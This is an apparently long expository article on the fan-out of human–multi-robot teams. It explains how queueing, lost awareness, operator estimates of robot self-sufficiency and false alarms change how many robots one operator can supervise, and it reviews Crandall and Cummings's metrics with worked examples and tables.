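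Crandall and Cummings obtained all three numbers from one experiment, in which twelve people collected objects from a maze with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, but teams of six and eight left significantly more robots behind in the maze than teams of two and four. The best team size is six if robots are cheap and four if losing one is unacceptable, so the researchers put the observed fan-out between four and six.

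The prediction varied even more. When the researchers put measurements from the two-robot sessions into *NT* / *IT* + 1, they got a fan-out well below four. The prediction rose with every increase in team size, but it reached the observed range only with measurements from six and eight robots. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, while neglect time rose sharply. The researchers counted a period of neglect as over when the robot reached its goal or the operator stepped in. With only two robots, operators had time to spare and cut those periods short by repeatedly correcting routes. With more robots, operators let each one reach its goal and also sent the robots deeper into the maze. The average number of active robots has a similar weakness as an estimate of fan-out, since it can't exceed the number of robots the operator has.

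Designers still use the equation to choose team sizes. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used it in planning a simulated building inspection, then had six experienced drone pilots supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Total output rose without a plateau, from about 200 inspection points with 5 drones to 380 with 10 and 480 with 15. But the pilots' scores on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10. The exact figures are uncertain with only six pilots, but the choice of fleet size clearly depends on the goal. A company that wanted the most inspections would choose 15 drones, while one that required pilots to know what each drone was doing might stop at 5.

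### What the equation leaves out

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for identical, independent robots, which is the best way to read it. The bound is only as accurate as the neglect time and interaction time used to calculate it. If those times come from an operator with time to spare, as in the two-robot sessions, the calculated fan-out can be lower than what a busy operator achieves.

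Real teams usually fall short partly because interaction time can grow with the number of robots. Suppose each additional robot adds three seconds to every interaction in the nine-minute example. With eight robots, each interaction takes 81 seconds, and serving the other seven takes almost nine and a half minutes, longer than the neglect time. Fan-out therefore falls from ten to seven. Olsen and Goodrich expected interactions to lengthen but didn't include this in the formula.

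The equation also has no term for the task. It can give a fan-out of ten for a search with only two targets, where no more than two robots are useful. It leaves out the time operators spend keeping robots out of each other's way, and it makes no allowance for robots that work slowly or badly.

The equation uses average times, and its most serious omission is the variation around them. In the original example, an operator with ten robots has no free time, so if one interaction takes three minutes instead of one, each of the other nine robots waits an extra two minutes. Finishing early with the previous robot doesn't prevent this, because the next one doesn't need help yet. The equation leaves out this waiting, which later versions add.

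The equation predicts large fan-outs when robots rarely need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a person had to intervene while one robot practiced each of four manipulation tasks. The task that was easiest to supervise required 21 seconds of intervention during 2,472 seconds of robot operation, and the most demanding required 42 seconds during 1,365. At these rates, ten robots would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Dividing operating time by intervention time gives fan-outs of roughly 117 and 32. *Reverse to Advance* does not claim these fan-outs, and it cautions that the averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If three robots get stuck at the same moment, two have to wait, even if the operator was idle until then.

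## Waiting, queues and lost awareness

The simple fan-out equation describes an operator who helps each robot in turn, with each one needing help just as the operator finishes with the last. Real robots get stuck at irregular times, and the operator can't use idle time to help robots that get stuck later, so a team of the predicted size gets less done than the equation implies.

Delays add up quickly when interventions are long. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) uses an average of 161 seconds per intervention, taken from a test of remote driving. If four cars need help at the same time, the last one waits more than eight minutes while the operator helps the other three.

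Good planning removes only some of the loss. Nickerson and Skiena simulated cars that drove themselves except on certain stretches of road, such as traffic circles, where the operator had to take over. The operator could drive only one car at a time, so they staggered the departures to keep any two cars from needing the operator at once. They calculated effective fan-out by multiplying the number of cars by the time one car needed alone, then dividing by the time the whole team took. When 30% of the route needed the operator, the simple equation predicted a fan-out of 3.3. The simulated teams averaged 2.8 when the cars took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. They fell short of the prediction because the operator's tasks, though known in advance, didn't fit together without gaps.

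### Ten robots and one operator

When robots need help at unpredictable times, queueing theory gives their average wait for the operator. The relevant model is a finite-source queue, in which all requests come from a fixed number of robots and a robot that is already waiting can't make another request.

The earlier example had ten robots, each with a neglect time of nine minutes and an interaction time of one minute. This version treats those times as the averages of exponential distributions, so many are short and a few are very long. The robots are identical and independent, and the operator notices every request immediately.

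The calculation starts with one robot and adds the others one at a time. For a team of *n* robots, let *R*<sub>n</sub> be the average time from a robot's request until the operator has finished with it, *X*<sub>n</sub> the number of requests the operator completes per minute, and *L*<sub>n</sub> the average number of robots being served or waiting. Starting from *L*<sub>0</sub> = 0,

*R*<sub>n</sub> = *IT* × (1 + *L*<sub>n−1</sub>)

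*X*<sub>n</sub> = *n* / (*NT* + *R*<sub>n</sub>)

*L*<sub>n</sub> = *X*<sub>n</sub> × *R*<sub>n</sub>.

The first line works because a robot that asks for help finds, on average, as many robots ahead of it as a team with one fewer robot would have waiting or being served. The second line divides the number of robots by the time one robot takes to run, wait and be served.

With one robot, *R* is 1 minute, *X* is 1 / 10 = 0.1 and *L* is 0.1. With two, *R* is 1.1 minutes, *X* is 2 / 10.1 = 0.198 and *L* is 0.218. With ten, *R* is 3.02 minutes, *X* is 0.832 and *L* is 2.51. The average number of robots working is *X* × *NT*, the average number being served is *X* × *IT*, and the average wait for the operator is *R* − *IT*.

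| Robots in the team | Working | Being served | Waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.4 minutes |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.7 minutes |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.0 minutes |
| 12 | 8.3 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 3.1 minutes |
| 15 | 8.8 | 0.98 | 5.2 | 5.3 minutes |

With ten robots, the simple equation predicts that nine are working, one is being served and none are waiting. In the queueing model, about 7.5 are working, 0.83 are being served and 1.7 are waiting. A robot that needs help waits two minutes on average for an interaction that takes one minute. The operator is idle 17% of the time, but 78% of requests arrive when the operator is busy.

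In this model, each added robot raises the average number working, but by less than the one before. The first robot adds 0.9 working robots, the tenth adds 0.5 and the fifteenth adds about 0.1. No more than nine robots can be working on average, however large the team, because the operator completes at most one interaction per minute and each interaction keeps a robot working for nine minutes.

The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, and real interaction times may vary less, which would shorten the waits. But making only the robots more predictable wouldn't help. If every robot ran for exactly nine minutes between requests while interaction times stayed exponential, the averages in the table would be the same, because long interactions would still disrupt the spacing of the requests. The order in which the operator serves identical robots doesn't change the average wait either,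 unless the operator can tell which problems will be quick.

### Three kinds of waiting

The queue assumes that an operator who is free will immediately help a robot that needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots lose because the operator hasn't noticed a problem. (UAVs are uncrewed aerial vehicles.) They divided a robot's waiting into three parts:

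- *Interaction waits* occur while the operator is attending to the robot but is still working out what is wrong and what to do.
- *Queue waits* occur while the operator is busy with another robot.
- *Waits from lost situation awareness* occur when the operator doesn't realize that the robot needs help.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Operators may lose it when they have too much to do, or when they have so little to do that they become bored and complacent.

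Interaction waits are already part of interaction time, so Cummings and Mitchell added only the other two:

*WT* = sum of queue waits + sum of waits from lost awareness

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Waiting goes in the denominator because it lengthens the time a robot is out of action after each period of neglect. If a robot runs for nine minutes, waits for one and then needs one minute of service, the wait reduces fan-out from 10 to 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell intended the result as a more realistic upper limit, not the exact number of vehicles a person can control.

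The data came from a simulated mission in which one person supervised four aircraft sent to destroy enemy air defenses. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when threats or targets changed and answered questions from a simulated superior officer. Twelve people took part, most of them with military or flying experience. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

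Each participant used one of four scheduling displays, with three people per display. The manual display was a table of times, and the passive display showed the same information as a color-coded timeline. The active display also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator and recommended schedule changes to reduce the workload in those periods. With the "superactive" display, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

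Lost awareness caused most of the waiting. These waits averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 81.5 for interaction waits and 35 for queue waits, and their share of the total rose from 63% in the easier session to 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, predicted capacity dropped by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Even with the superactive display, which automated the weapons, it dropped by 36%.

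The active display was meant to help operators prepare for busy periods, but they became preoccupied with it. They kept requesting schedule changes to relieve predicted conflicts, and following a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. Meanwhile they lost track of aircraft that needed help, and long queues formed late in the harder session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

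The study had three people per display, so it is weak evidence about which display is best. The display had no statistically significant overall effect on waits from lost awareness, although the active and superactive groups differed significantly in the harder session. There is stronger evidence that lost awareness causes more waiting than queues do, because this was true in both sessions. But with only four aircraft, queues would usually be short, so the balance could be different in a larger team.

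How Cummings and Mitchell measured lost awareness also affects that comparison. They inferred it whenever an aircraft had a problem and the operator wasn't engaged in any task. This could include time when the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it before selecting the aircraft. Counting that time as interaction time would leave the revised fan-out unchanged, because the formula adds interaction time and lost-awareness time. But it would lower the original prediction, making the overestimate smaller than 36% to 67%.

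Waits also depend on team size, which the formula is supposed to predict. In the queueing example, waits measured with four robots give a fan-out of 7.6, while waits measured with ten give 4.0. The actual and predicted team sizes agree at about six robots, where the formula gives 6.2. At that size, almost exactly one robot on average is waiting or being served, so the revised formula gives the team size at which about one robot at a time is out of action. This is a reasonable standard for aircraft that may be lost while they wait, but larger teams can still produce more. In the example, ten robots get about 50% more done than six.

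### The best team size when waiting has a cost

A designer who knows what robots and delays cost can choose a team size directly. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007) extended the time-based models by relating operator performance to mission cost and complexity.

In the queueing example, the best team size depends on prices, even when the operator and robots stay the same. Suppose, using invented prices, that a working robot earns $10 an hour and every robot in the team costs $5 an hour. The tenth robot adds 0.51 working robots, or $5.10 an hour, which covers its cost. The eleventh adds only 0.42, or $4.20 an hour, so the best team has ten robots. If each robot costs $7 an hour, the best size is seven. If each robot costs $5 but every hour of waiting also costs $20, because a neglected robot may be damaged, the best size is five.

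Participants faced a similar trade-off in a later study with the maze task, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008). They again lost a point for each vehicle left behind. In the basic version of the task, their score was highest with four to six vehicles and appeared to fall with eight.

A simple queue can't explain a fall, since adding a robot never makes the rest of the team less productive in total. Operators could also have left the extra vehicles unused, but the average participant with eight vehicles sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Participants also sent too many in towards the end, then tried to get them out in the last minute, often too late. Part of the loss therefore came from operators misjudging how many vehicles they could handle.

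### How busy an operator should be

Utilization is the share of time the operator spends serving robots. In the queueing example it equals the "being served" column, so an operator with ten robots has a utilization of 83%. The simple equation, which leaves out waiting, gives the same operator a utilization of 100%.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once utilization exceeded 70%. A designer who applied that limit to the example would stop at seven robots, because eight would keep the operator busy 71% of the time. But the limit is a rule of thumb that doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. An operator busy 70% of the time with easy confirmations may cope better than one busy 50% of the time with hard problems.

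High utilization lengthens waits even if the operator works equally well. In the table, going from eight to twelve robots raises utilization from 71% to 92% and more than doubles the average wait. Operators can lengthen waits further by attending less efficiently when they are busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that waits caused by inefficient attention were significantly longer at high utilization. Their simulation of one operator with several vehicles reproduced their data more accurately, and made better predictions for other team structures, when it included this effect.

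Utilization can be low even when the team is running poorly. Suppose the operator in the ten-robot example takes an average of three minutes to notice each robot that needs help. Adding those three minutes to *NT* in the second line of the recursion lowers utilization from 83% to 70% and the number of robots working from 7.5 to 6.3. The operator appears to have more time to spare because fewer robots are running and generating requests. A manager who looked only at utilization might respond by assigning more robots.

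An average over a whole session can also hide a few minutes of overload. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the fan-out models to predict supervisory failures in real time. Such a prediction could warn an operator during a mission, whereas fan-out mainly helps in choosing the team size beforehand.

### Simulating a mixed fleet

The recursion works only for identical robots with constant average times. Researchers usually simulate the events one by one for a fleet that combines aircraft, boats and submarines, or for a short mission in which the workload changes.

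A discrete-event simulation keeps a clock and a list of each vehicle's next event. It draws a random time until each vehicle needs help, then moves the clock to the earliest one. If the operator is free, service begins and the program draws a random completion time. If the operator is busy, the vehicle joins the queue. When service ends, the vehicle goes back to work with a new random time until its next request, and the operator turns to another vehicle. Repeating the mission thousands of times gives the average wait and how often a wait exceeds some dangerous length.

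Each type of vehicle can have its own neglect and interaction times, so averages across the fleet can be misleading. Suppose half of all interactions take 12 seconds and half take 108, for an average of one minute. If a vehicle needs help while the operator is busy, the operator will be in one of the long interactions nine times out of ten. Waits are therefore longer than if every interaction took one minute, even though utilization could be the same.

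The simulation can also include delays in noticing, which Donmez and colleagues made depend on the operator's utilization. Bertuccelli and Cummings describe models that treat the operator's work as a queue and allow for delays from choosing a vehicle and from lost awareness.

Researchers need data from real operators to set these times. Crandall and Cummings estimated four random processes from people's behavior: how a vehicle's state changes when the operator attends to it, how it changes when the operator doesn't, which vehicle the operator chooses next, and how long the switch takes. In a study with 64 participants, they built the model from one version of the maze task. The model described that version accurately, and they judged its predictions reasonably good when they changed the interface or the vehicles' autonomy. Predicting the effects of such changes is a harder test than fitting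 existing data, though the mission and the simulator stayed the same.

Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a test environment in which one operator supervises aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. The environment extends an MIT simulator, originally designed for surveillance and identification tasks, by adding an asset to protect and several simultaneous enemies. Since a delay may matter far more when an enemy is close to the asset, the average wait across all vehicles is a poor guide to whether the operator will succeed.

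More detailed models can include losses that a simple queue omits. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, designed a model in which each additional vehicle adds less to the mission's total output, until adding more vehicles reduces it. Bush (2015), in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*, applied queueing analysis to fleets served by a pool of operators.

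### A low average load

*Reverse to Advance*, the July 2026 robot-learning paper with the low intervention times, illustrates the difference between average load and waiting. Its robots practiced a difficult task, such as fitting a disk over a rod, then did the easier reverse task to reset the scene. When the reset failed, the robot stopped and returned its arm to the starting position, and a person put the objects back.

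The researchers estimated the load on one person serving *N* such robots as

utilization = *N* × *T*<sub>int</sub> / *T*<sub>auto</sub>,

where *T*<sub>int</sub> is the total time the person spent on recovery for one robot and *T*<sub>auto</sub> is the time that robot spent practicing. For ten robots, the 8.5% and 30.8% given earlier are the results for the disk and for a test tube, while a brush comes to 22.3% and a computer mouse to 23.6%. All four are far below 70%, but as the researchers caution, they set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waits.

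The finite-source queue gives a rough estimate of the waits that the 30.8% figure does not show. If the ten robots failed independently and recovery times were exponentially distributed, about 27% of requests would arrive while the operator was busy. The average wait across all requests would be about a third as long as a typical recovery. That delay would matter little for a robot that stops safely, as these do, but much more for an aircraft heading into danger.

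The estimate assumes that robots need help independently of one another. This is doubtful, because ten robots that run the same learned program and begin a round of practice together may meet the same difficulty at about the same time. The estimate also comes from measurements of one robot at a time, and its formula omits the time a person would take to notice an alert, find the right robot and walk over to it.

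The researchers propose staggering the robots' practice and queueing any alerts that still overlap, so that only the robots awaiting recovery stop. There should be ample time for staggering, because each task involved 17 to 41 minutes of practice and 10 to 11 hours of computer training, during which the robot needed no operator. The researchers did not test the schedule on a group of robots.

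## The operator's estimate of how long a robot can be left

To prepare for busy periods, an operator must know roughly when each robot will next need help, and often has to guess. Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes, but its operator expects it to get stuck after six. The operator will probably return at six minutes, and a researcher who times the gap between visits will record a neglect time of six minutes instead of nine.

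Perkins and colleagues built their 2025 model around this problem, arguing that neglect time confounds the robot's abilities with the operator's. Olsen and Goodrich had used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy, which works only if nobody cuts the period short. The new model replaces it with two times: how long the robot can operate without help, and how long the operator estimates that it can.

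The robot's ability determines potential fan-out, the number of robots one operator could handle under ideal conditions. This is an upper bound because even an operator with perfect timing can't make a robot run unattended for longer than it is able to. Actual fan-out, the number the operator achieves, falls further below the potential as the operator's estimate departs from what the robot can do. In his dissertation, Perkins concludes that the match between the operator's estimate and the robots' ability, rather than the robots' autonomy alone, determines how large a team can grow.

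Better robots may therefore bring no benefit at first. In the earlier example, doubling the time a robot can be left from nine minutes to 18 raised predicted fan-out from 10 to 19. But operators used to the old version who keep returning after nine minutes can still look after only 10.

### Returning too early and too late

An invented example shows the effect of each error. An operator has ten identical robots. Each can run for exactly nine minutes after a one-minute interaction, and it keeps working during the interaction. The operator always returns to a robot when the estimated time is up. The calculation uses only the arithmetic of the service cycle, not the 2025 model's formula.

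| Operator's estimate | Robots the operator serves | Average number working | Operator's free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5 | 5 | none |
| 6 minutes | 7 | 7 | none |
| 9 minutes | 10 | 10 | none |
| 14 minutes | 10 | 6.7 | 33% |
| 19 minutes | 10 | 5 | 50% |

An operator who estimates that a robot can be left for four minutes visits each one every five minutes and has time for only five of the ten. Those five never stop, but half of the visits are unnecessary, and the other five robots stand idle. An operator who estimates 19 minutes serves all ten robots and then has nothing to do for ten minutes, while each robot stands still for half of every cycle.

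Both errors leave five robots working, but an operator who returns too early is always busy and seems to have too many robots, while one who returns too late seems to have time for more. If idle robots cost nothing and come to no harm, adding robots would help the second operator, who would have ten working on average with 20 robots.

The example also shows that using a single neglect time can give the wrong fan-out. With the robot's true neglect time of nine minutes, the simple equation predicts a fan-out of ten in every row. With the time between visits instead, it predicts the right number when the operator returns early but far too many when the operator returns late (15 robots for an estimate of 14 minutes and 20 for an estimate of 19). The equation never underestimates fan-out in this example, which fits the finding by Perkins and colleagues that the two most common fan-out models both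 overestimate it.

Real operators may not follow their estimates so strictly. An operator who expects robots to last four minutes but serves all ten in turn will return to each one after nine minutes, so the underestimate does no harm. Something similar happened in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, where operators interrupted the robots less in larger teams. A heavier workload can therefore keep operators from returning too early, but not from returning too late.

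### The escape-room simulations

To test ideas like these, researchers need a task in which they can measure both how long a robot can be left and how long the operator thinks it can be left. In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) describe two simulations they designed for this purpose. Both are modeled on escape rooms, games in which a group searches for clues and keys to get out before time runs out.

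In the first simulation, the player directs identical robots one at a time around a flat map. The robots fetch keys, marked by letter and color, and deliver them to locks that conceal more information and keys. A player who stays with one robot can't finish in time. The robots only travel in a straight line to the chosen spot and load or unload a key when told to, so the researchers can calculate from the distance and the robot's speed how long it will work by itself. They can change that time by changing the speed.

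During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. After leaving the robot, the player can no longer watch it. Instead, the overall map shows a path projected from the player's estimate, and a timer counts down the estimated time. This lets the researchers separate time spent with a robot from time spent away, which is very hard when an operator can glance at any robot at any moment. The program also records how many robots are active each second, and the researchers compare this number with the fan-out models' predictions.

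The design makes the estimate unusually important. On an ordinary display, an operator who expected a robot to last 14 minutes might notice after ten that it had stopped. Here the player doesn't have to remember the estimate because a timer counts it down, but any mistake in it goes uncorrected until the timer reaches zero. A model that includes the estimate should perform particularly well in a task like this, and may perform less well where operators can see their robots.

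The simulation also counts any activity as acceptable performance. A robot on its way to fetch a useless key adds as much to measured fan-out as one carrying the key that opens the last lock. The measure therefore shows how many robots a person keeps moving, but gives little information about how much work gets done.

### The follow-up under uncertainty

In the second simulation, the player can give a robot a queue of tasks, such as going to a room, searching it for a key of a certain color and taking that key to a door. The map has walls, and other vehicles that the player doesn't control get in the way. A robot can see only two squares in each direction. If something blocks its path, it looks for another route. If there is none, the player has to clear the robot's queue and sort out the jam.

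Self-sufficient time is harder to determine here because the player may interrupt a robot that would have kept working. The researchers add the time the robot had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its projected path without changing route. The upper bound is therefore partly a projection, which they acknowledge is an estimate that may need calibration when heavy traffic forces frequent detours.

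In some trials, robots message the player when they have no task, are taking another route, or have a problem with their path or a key. A "no task" message should reduce idle time when the player overestimates how long a robot can be left, since the player needn't wait for the expected time to pass. It doesn't help a player who returns too early, but the projected path could, because it shows how much of the robot's planned route remains.

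Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) then tested the model with added uncertainty in *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*. In a new test domain, apparently this second simulation, the uncertainty came from the environment, the robots' behavior and the interactions between people and robots. They found that the new model again predicted fan-out more accurately than two earlier ones, and they identified changes that could improve the accuracy of all the models. Part of the earlier models' error may therefore come from how researchers measure the times.

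They also claim that the new model stays bounded when researchers calibrate it for measurement error, while the earlier models do not. This could matter because a small correction to interaction time can make the simple equation predict an absurdly large team. A robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 6 seconds has a predicted fan-out of 11. Correcting the interaction time down by 3 seconds raises the prediction to 21, and correcting it down by 5 seconds raises it to 61. The prediction grows without limit as the corrected interaction time approaches zero.

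In the new model, potential fan-out is the upper bound on the result, and a mismatch between operator and robot can only lower the result. Perkins reports that this bound allowed calibration to improve the model's predictions where the unbounded models failed. But a bounded prediction can still be wrong. If the true fan-out is four and the bound is 12, the model can predict any value up to 12. The bound itself will be too high if the projected self-sufficient times are too long.

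### False alarms

An operator who can judge how long robots can be left alone may still turn to one that doesn't need help. Elara and colleagues revised fan-out for this reason in 2010. Their revision adds the demand from false alarms caused by erroneous interactions, which they warn can make the task fail. They tested it with virtual and real humanoid soccer robots, under both teleoperation and semi-autonomous control. The predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case.

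Counting an extra demand on the operator must lower the predicted fan-out, so the size of the drop matters more than its direction. In the nine-minute example, suppose the operator makes one unnecessary 30-second check on each robot per cycle, without interrupting the robot. Each robot then takes 1.5 minutes of the operator's time in every ten-minute cycle, up from one minute, and fan-out falls from 10 to 6.7.

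False alarms and early returns both waste the operator's time, but they can have different remedies. An operator who always comes back after six minutes needs a better idea of what the robot can do, while false alarms from a misleading warning light call for a better light. An operator who checks at the slightest sign of trouble will make more unnecessary visits but miss fewer robots that have stopped. Elara and colleagues' revision includes the unnecessary visits, while Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times include the delays when an operator fails to notice a problem. A designer who used only one of these corrections could raise the predicted fan-out just by making the operator more or less cautious.

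### Trust and its limits as an explanation

Human-factors researchers call a person's trust in a machine calibrated when the person relies on it about as much as its abilities justify. The operator's estimate of a robot's self-sufficient time expresses part of this trust in minutes. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes, an operator who expects four trusts it too little, and one who expects 19 trusts it too much. Both errors reduce the number of robots working.

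People perform badly when they have lost touch with a task, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Direct and Indirect Communication* (2021), a study of several operators working with a team of robots, lists a lack of trust in the system and in the other operators as one cause, along with a lack of engagement and awareness. The study examined how communication between operators affects trust, awareness and workload, so it doesn't show how many fewer robots an operator can supervise because of distrust.

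Too much trust is also hard to identify from behavior. In Cummings and Mitchell's data on lost awareness, an operator who had forgotten an aircraft would look the same as one who wrongly believed it was fine. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking operators beforehand to estimate how long the aircraft could be left alone, as in the escape room.

In the first escape-room simulation, however, the robots move at a set speed and don't break down, so a player who gets the time wrong has probably misjudged a distance, and the error need not reflect trust. In the second simulation, a robot may or may not get through the traffic, so the player's estimate is closer to trust in the usual sense.

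An operator may also return early for a good reason. A player who discovers which key opens a lock should redirect a robot that is halfway to the wrong key, even though the robot could have kept going for several minutes. Perkins allows for this by describing the human component as the operator's attentional strategy, which is broader than an estimate of what the robot can do. But under this definition, a gap between the two times no longer shows that the operator made a mistake.

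Even an operator whose estimates are correct on average loses some of the robots' working time when the robots are unpredictable. Suppose the nine-minute robots actually run for four minutes half the time and 14 minutes the other half. An operator who expects nine minutes will find that half of them have been stopped for five minutes, and will interrupt the others five minutes early. With ten robots, an average of 7.5 would be working, even though the average estimate matches the average ability. To detect this loss, researchers would have to compare the estimated and actual times for each interaction separately.

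### Support for the model

Perkins reports that the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones in three successive experiments, and he extended it to operators who command robots in groups. Many fan-out formulas have been tested less. But the model's developers did most of this validation, and the conference papers probably report some of the same experiments as the dissertation, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Goodrich's involvement in the first paper carries some weight because he helped create the model that the paper criticizes, but it doesn't make the test independent. The source code for both simulations is public, so other groups could repeat the experiments or try the model on operators who can watch their robots continuously.

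The new model includes a separate measurement of the operator that the simple equation lacks, so some improvement in accuracy is unsurprising. The harder test for a designer is whether estimates collected with a small team can predict the fan-out of a large one. If operators change how they allocate attention as team size changes, as they seem to have done in the maze experiment, measurements from two robots may produce wrong predictions in the new model, as they did in the old one.

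Earlier models do not always overestimate; the prediction from Crandall and Cummings's two-robot sessions, for example, was low. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations of an area survey in which the maximum team size was always at least as large as the fan-out prediction, and concludes that fan-out is a lower bound in practical situations.

Part of this conflict arises because the researchers count different things. In the queueing example from the previous section, waiting leaves fewer of the ten robots working than the simple equation predicts, and the number working is what Perkins and colleagues measure. But adding more robots still raises that number, so the largest useful team is bigger than ten.

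## Metrics for the whole human-robot team

Designers need more than an accurate fan-out to know what to improve. Suppose two teams have robots that can run unattended for 60 seconds. In team A, each interaction takes 18 seconds and a robot waits 2 seconds for the operator. In team B, an interaction takes 5 seconds, but a robot waits 15 seconds because the operator is slow to notice that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell's formula, which adds waiting to interaction time, gives both teams a fan-out of 4. An interface that halved interaction time would raise team A's fan-out to about 6.5 but team B's only to 4.4.

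A team's score on its task has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (2008), Donmez, Pina and Cummings point out that people can compensate for a poor design, so a team may score well despite a design flaw. Because of this weakness, Crandall and Cummings proposed measuring the parts of a team separately and combining the results in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007).

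### Requirements for a set of metrics

Crandall and Cummings doubted that any single metric would suit every mission. They proposed three requirements for a set of metrics:

- *It identifies the limits of the operator and the robots.* Without this, a designer can't tell whether a team is too large or its robots need more autonomy.
- *It contains the key performance parameters.* These are quantities that may describe only part of the system but indicate how well the whole team performs.
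- *It has predictive power.* Nobody can test every combination of mission, surroundings and team size, so measurements from a few conditions should predict performance in others.

A good prediction is accurate, meaning close to what happens, and consistent, meaning that it doesn't depend on which condition the data came from.

In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, participants had to find a city on the map whenever a robot picked up an object. The time this took was one key performance parameter, and faster searchers scored higher (the paper prints the correlation as −717, presumably meaning −0.717). This doesn't prove that faster searches would improve a team's score, because people who search quickly may also be better at the rest of the task.

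### Interaction, neglect and attention

Crandall and Cummings derived three classes of metrics from two control loops, one between operator and robot and the other between robot and world.

*Interaction efficiency* describes what happens while the operator works with a robot. Interaction time is the simplest example, but a shorter interaction isn't always a better one. Crandall and Cummings therefore also define a robot's average performance during an interaction:

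(1 / *IT*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*IT*</sup> E[*II*(*t*)] d*t*.

Here *II*(*t*), the interaction impact, is the robot's performance *t* seconds after the interaction began, and E is its expected value. A robot that stands still for the first 12 seconds of a 16-second interaction and then works at full capacity averages 0.25. A robot that works at full capacity throughout averages 1, however long the interaction lasts.

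*Neglect efficiency* describes how a robot performs while the operator attends to something else. Its metrics include neglect time and the average height of the neglect curve over that time.

*Attention allocation efficiency* describes how well the operator divides time among the robots. Measures include switching time and the time robots wait because the operator hasn't noticed them. Researchers can also measure how often the operator chooses the robot that most needs attention. They rarely know the best choice for certain, but they can simulate different strategies and compare the operator's choices with those of the most successful strategy.

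The classes overlap. For example, the time a robot spends in a queue depends on how long interactions take, how often robots need help and which robot the operator serves first. Robots that work together might require a fourth class, which Crandall and Cummings left out because their robots had independent tasks.

### Diagnosing the maze teams

The maze experiment shows how these measurements can guide a design. The participants, mostly students, each completed one session with every team size and then repeated the first two sizes. The researchers estimated interaction time from mouse activity. They counted a robot as waiting from when it reached its goal until the operator attended to it.

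The table gives the average times in seconds from Crandall and Cummings. The last two columns are calculated from those averages. The operator's share is team size times interaction time, divided by the length of the whole cycle.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Share of cycle a robot waits | Share of time the operator is serving robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% | 74% |
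| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% | 93% |

With eight robots, each one waits for half of every cycle. Most of that waiting must come from the operator having too much to do, because the operator is serving robots 93% of the time. In team B, by contrast, the problem was the operator's attention. The next table shows the estimated effects of three remedies for this team. The first two estimates assume that the operator stays 93% busy, and the sizes of those improvements are invented.

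| Remedy | Wait time | Average number of robots active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 seconds | 4.0 |
| Better interface: each interaction takes 3 seconds less | 45 seconds | 4.7 |
| More capable robot: neglect time is 20 seconds longer | 48 seconds | 5.2 |
| Better guidance of attention: the operator is never idle | 58 seconds | 4.3 |

The better interface cuts waiting by a third even though the operator is no better at choosing robots. The last row shows the most that guidance can achieve if it only removes idle time. Guidance would help much more in team B, where the operator has time to spare but overlooks stopped robots.

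These times don't show whether the operator served the right robot. Crandall and Cummings estimated that operators made the best choice less often in larger teams. Guidance could therefore still help by directing them to a robot that has to leave the maze before time runs out. Operators may also have spent some of their busy time on unnecessary route changes.

Crandall and Cummings recommended the other two remedies. One was a tool to help operators find cities. The other was to let robots set their own goals, because a robot that had reached its goal could do nothing until someone gave it another.

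### Predicting other team sizes

Crandall and Cummings also tested whether data from one team size could predict the results for other sizes. With the times in the first table, the formula that includes waiting predicts 1.8 from the two-robot sessions and 1.6 from the eight-robot sessions. The two predictions are close because wait time rises along with neglect time, but both are far below the observed four to six. An earlier method by Crandall and colleagues, based on average performance as well as time, predicted five from the six-robot sessions and three from each of the others.

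The researchers then built a simulation that used metrics from all three classes. It was an early version of the four-process model described earlier. Using data from one team size, they averaged 10,000 simulated results to predict how many objects each team would collect and how many robots it would lose.

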